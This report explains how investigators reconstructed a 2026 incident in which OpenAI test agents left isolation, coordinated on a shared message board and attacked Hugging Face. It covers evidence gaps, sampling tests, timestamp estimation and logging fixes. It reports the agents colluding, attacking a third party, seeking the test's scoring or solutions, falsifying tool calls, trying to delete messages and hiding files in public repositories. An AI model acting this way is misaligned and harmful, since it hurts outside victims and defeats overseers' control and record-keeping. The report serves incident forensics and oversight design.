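In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agent instances in an internal test of how well its models could exploit software flaws. The instances were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages on a shared server, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the attack was unintended, and an internal research model was responsible for much of the activity. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, later spent six days at OpenAI working out what the instances had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and how they tested whether their records were complete.

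The reconstruction used one snapshot and a set of event records. OpenAI made the snapshot, a copy of the message board, on 20 July. The event records were about 1,300 transcripts, each from a single instance.

| | Copy of the message board | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Messages and shared files | Reasoning, tool calls and results |
| Author of a message | A name the author chose | The instance that posted it |
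| Readers of a message | Not included | Included |
| Failed attempts to post | Not included | Included |
| Times | One for each entry | Approximate start and end of each run |
| Effect of a container reset | None | Loss of recent entries |

Any instance could post under any name, so the names on the board did not prove authorship. On 13 July, one instance posted that it had accidentally impersonated another.

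### A message board copied a week later

The message board was part of a server from which the instances installed software, and each message was a separate entry. OpenAI's copy contains about 20 million entries. The agents began their messages with the letters "zz", which narrowed the search to about 1.2 million entries. Most of these were fragments of roughly 6,000 files that agents split up to share, and about 63,000 were ordinary messages. Counting entries would therefore have given about 17 times the actual number of messages and files.

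*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI identified an attack on its own server on 19 July and realised the next day that the Hugging Face breach was the same incident. By then, the attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week.

Unlike a short-lived process, a message stays on the server until someone deletes it. If nobody deleted any, the copy contains every message posted since the server was set up and is as complete as an event stream of posts. But a deleted message would leave no trace in the copy.

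An earlier message board was lost this way. OpenAI replaced the server on 6 July after an outage, and the new one started empty. The copy therefore contains nothing that agents wrote on the old server, and Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the replacement.

The investigators searched the transcripts for attempts by agents to delete messages from the new server. They found some attempts but no successes. However, they had no transcripts from the last day before OpenAI made the copy. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to the machines running the server, which would have made deletion much easier. The investigators considered it unlikely that deletions had materially changed the copy but couldn't rule it out.

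A more direct test would be to search the copy for posts that the server had accepted, according to the transcripts. Comparing totals doesn't work. The investigators' AI classifiers found about 110,000 apparently distinct messages in the transcripts, far more than the copy contains, but Wijk and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to failed posts and partly to duplicates.

### Tracing messages to their authors

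OpenAI selected the first transcripts, about 285 of them, by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. To see how much this set covered, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the instance that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they matched only three of those to an instance.

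OpenAI searched for the same 15 messages in more detail and found six. With so few messages, both estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is about 4% to 48% for three out of 15, and 16% to 68% for six. OpenAI then repeated the test with 2,000 random messages, of which roughly 300 clearly concerned the attack. It traced 25% of those 300 to the set (95% confidence interval about 20% to 30%). The search could miss an author whose transcript was in the set, so the true share was probably a little higher, and the investigators use a figure of roughly 30%.

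The missing transcripts had led to mistakes. Wijk and colleagues had taken the word "PHASEONE", which appeared in many messages, for a phase of some large project. It was an agent's name, usually that of an instance that had sent hundreds of assignments to others.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied every test transcript from 7–13 July that contained the address of the message board followed by "zz". The rule found 1,196 transcripts, many of them already in the first set, and brought the total to about 1,300. Wijk and colleagues then repeated the test with another 100 messages:

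| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Traced to the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Traced to an agent but not to the action | 6 |
| Not traced to any agent | 1 |

They concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it. These are reasonable best estimates, but with a sample of 100 messages, we can only be 95% confident that the first figure is at least about 95% and the second at least about 87%.

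The test also measures the share of messages, not instances. Suppose 60 instances had each posted one message, and all 60 transcripts were missing. The set would lack 5% of the instances on the board but only 0.1% of the messages, and a sample of 100 messages would have a 91% chance of including none of theirs. Agents that wrote more are more likely to appear in the sample, just as longer-running processes are more likely to appear in a process listing.

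The test does not cover agents that communicated only elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that this area held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that agents exchanged through the server, but some agents also shared files through outside services. The search rule and the test both started from the main board, so both can miss the same agents, much as two recorders can miss the same processes in the two-record estimate.

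### Resets and early endings

Most of the transcripts were missing a small amount of activity. One cause was container resets, which returned an instance to an earlier state and erased the most recent part of its transcript. Messages the instance had already posted stayed on the board. One agent noted in its reasoning that it didn't remember sending some messages under its name.

Wijk and colleagues estimated this loss separately from the message test. They took the resets whose length they could judge with some confidence, assumed the others were similar, and calculated that resets had erased 7.5% of the instances' running time after the instances found the board. They think this overstates the lost activity, which they put at 3–4%. That fits the message test, but outsiders can't check the adjustment because OpenAI redacted the reasons for it.

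Other transcripts seem to stop too soon. Three of the sampled messages were posted between 30 minutes and 3.5 hours after the last entry in the posting agent's transcript. In the longest case, the message came from a background program that the agent had started, so the container must still have been running, but the agent may not have been. A record of when the agent ended would settle this, and process records from the sandbox would show how long the background program ran.

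At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large number of agents stopped at the same time, including the main coordinators of the attack. They came from two batches with different start times, so they are unlikely to have all reached the end of their allotted work at once. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents killed them but don't know what.

Agents had falsified some tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, so the transcripts were not entirely reliable either, though every case the investigators found was a small test.

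### Estimating the time of each action

The transcripts had no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said reconstructing them all would take too much time and computing power. Wijk and colleagues instead looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by running the `date` command or receiving a fresh reply from a website. They discarded times that contradicted the order of the transcript or its start and end times, then estimated the rest by linear interpolation.

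If entries *a* and *b* in a transcript have known times, the estimated time of an entry *k* between them is:

$$t_k = t_a + \frac{k-a}{b-a}\,(t_b-t_a)$$

For example, suppose entry 100 is at 14:00:00 and entry 140 is at 14:10:00. Entry 110 is a quarter of the way between them, so its estimated time is 14:02:30. This assumes that every step takes equally long. If the step from entry 104 to entry 105 was an 8-minute software build, and the other 39 steps shared the remaining 2 minutes equally, the real time of entry 110 was about 14:08:28 and the estimate is about six minutes early.

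Interpolation does not work before the first known time in a transcript or after the last. In those parts, the investigators extrapolated from nearby times if at least four of them fitted a straight line, and otherwise relied on the approximate start or end of the run.

To test the estimates, they removed one known time, estimated it from the others and measured the error. They did this for about 139,000 known times:

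| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median error | About 12 seconds |
| 90th percentile | About 1 minute |
| Within 5 minutes | 99.8% |
| Largest error | About 9 hours |

Nearly 300 estimates were therefore off by more than five minutes. The test also overstates the method's accuracy, because the known times tend to be close together. When the investigators removed one, they usually had another nearby to work from. Wijk and colleagues say that some estimates in long stretches without known times, or near the start or end of a transcript, could be wrong by hours.

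They also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. They had found ten of the times in the transcripts, and these were correct to within a few seconds. They had estimated the other ten, and all were correct to within a few minutes. This is a better test because it isn't limited to places with known times close by, but with only ten estimates, up to about 26% of such estimates could still be off by more than a few minutes.

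An error of 12 seconds hardly matters in a history of several days, but it makes the order of two agents' actions uncertain if they happened within the same minute. Larger errors can change which agent appears to have acted first. Three agents seem to have made the same technical discovery before the agent whose version became popular, and Wijk and colleagues mention inaccurate times as a possible explanation.

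### Hugging Face's recovered actions

Hugging Face investigated the attack using logs of what the agents had done, without access to their transcripts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes thousands of actions across "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes".

Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's fuller account, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions, in about 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. The actions came mainly from logs on an outside sandbox that the agents used as a base. Hugging Face compared these logs with its own. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an interactive replay of the attack, gives the exact total as 17,613.

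That total is a minimum, because it includes only the actions that Hugging Face could recover. The agents had full control of the outside sandbox, so they could have deleted its logs. According to Fortune (2026), most of the recorded actions failed, so a log of only successful actions would have left out most of what the agents tried.

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that Hugging Face corrected its description of how long the attack lasted. The recovered actions span about four and a half days, but the agents were inside the company's own systems for only about two and a half. The agents may also have acted before the first recovered action.

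Hugging Face's account describes the attacker as a single agent, but Wijk and colleagues counted about 700 instances. Without an instance ID on each command, a log from a shared sandbox doesn't reliably show how many instances used the sandbox.

The two investigations also drew different conclusions about the motive. Hugging Face believed the agent wanted to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues had access to the agents' reasoning and used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. About 60% mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators didn't check these classifications in detail. Many agents had both motives, and it would have been hard to tell the two apart using only the agents' actions.

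A third record came from a security company that had been monitoring public repositories on Hugging Face. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article, reports that the company found 544 objects that agents had stored in two repositories and retrieved 510 of them. The uploads span 8 hours and 36 minutes, about 8% of the period covered by Hugging Face's log. The last upload was at 01:38 on 12 July, within minutes of when many agents stopped, according to Wijk and colleagues. The upload times don't depend on the transcripts, so they are separate evidence of when the agents stopped. Investigators were still finding public traces in late September, when Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reported behaviour that earlier accounts had not covered.

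### A wiki's edit history

Collusion.wiki describes a separate case in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's posted about 18,000 times on public wikis, mostly in June. They were working on timed research questions and used the wikis to share answers. According to the site, these agents were probably not the swarm that attacked Hugging Face.

Most of the activity was on a little-used German-language wiki, whose administrator deleted many of the agents' pages. A copy of the remaining pages would have had the weakness that Wijk and colleagues worried about with the message board. Because the administrator deleted pages in alphabetical order, a copy made halfway through would also have overrepresented pages from the end of the alphabet.

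The wiki also kept an edit history, an event stream of changes that collusion.wiki used to reconstruct deleted pages. The history has gaps of its own. The main wiki saves every edit of more than 64 characters, and another site saves every edit of more than 100, but some shorter edits are missing and a few deleted pages can't be recovered. The missing edits may include answers that agents shared, since the answer to a research question may be a single number.

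Web server records show that within minutes of an edit, requests for the same page usually arrived from addresses belonging to OpenAI's web-reading tool, so agents were probably reading each other's posts. The copy of OpenAI's message board couldn't show these requests. The researchers had no transcripts, so they couldn't see what the agents did with the information. They also found more than 3,700 names, but this isn't a count of instances because an instance can change its name or share one with others.

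### Which gaps better records would have closed

| Gap | What would have closed it |
|---|---|
| Whether any instance's transcript was missing | A start record for every instance |
| Who wrote each message | An instance ID on each request to the server |
| Why many agents stopped on 12 July | An end record with the reason |
| The order of actions by different agents | A time on every action |
| Activity erased by container resets | A copy of each entry outside the container |
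| Possible deletions from the message board | A separate log of posts and deletions |
| Deleted wiki pages with only short edits | An edit history without a minimum length |
| Messages exchanged on other services | None of these records alone |
| What the agents were trying to achieve | The agents' reasoning, which start records and action times don't include |

Minimal start and end entries for every agent instance, as suggested earlier, would have given the investigators a list to check the transcripts against. Identifying which of the tens of thousands of instances had used the message board would also have required the server to save an instance ID with each post. The investigators could then have looked up a post's author instead of searching transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens.

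The missing action times should have been the easiest gap to close. OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions, so at least some times had been recorded outside the transcripts. If the transcripts had included the time of each action as it happened, there would have been no need to interpolate.

If the harness had sent each log entry to storage outside the container as it was written, the activity lost to resets would have been preserved. A copy made at the end of a run would still have missed that activity. A second log on the message board's server would have offered little protection once agents had administrator access to the machines running it.

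Better storage wouldn't have helped with messages that agents sent on other services. An agent's transcript may contain the messages it sent, but investigators have to know what to search for, and the service may have deleted its own copy.

More complete records also leave more to read. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of AI processing in six days. They relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although instances of that model had taken part in the attack. One of their analysis agents missed a large amount of data for an early chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Hugging Face also used AI to analyse its log. It tried commercial models first, but they blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands, so it ran an openly available model on its own machines.
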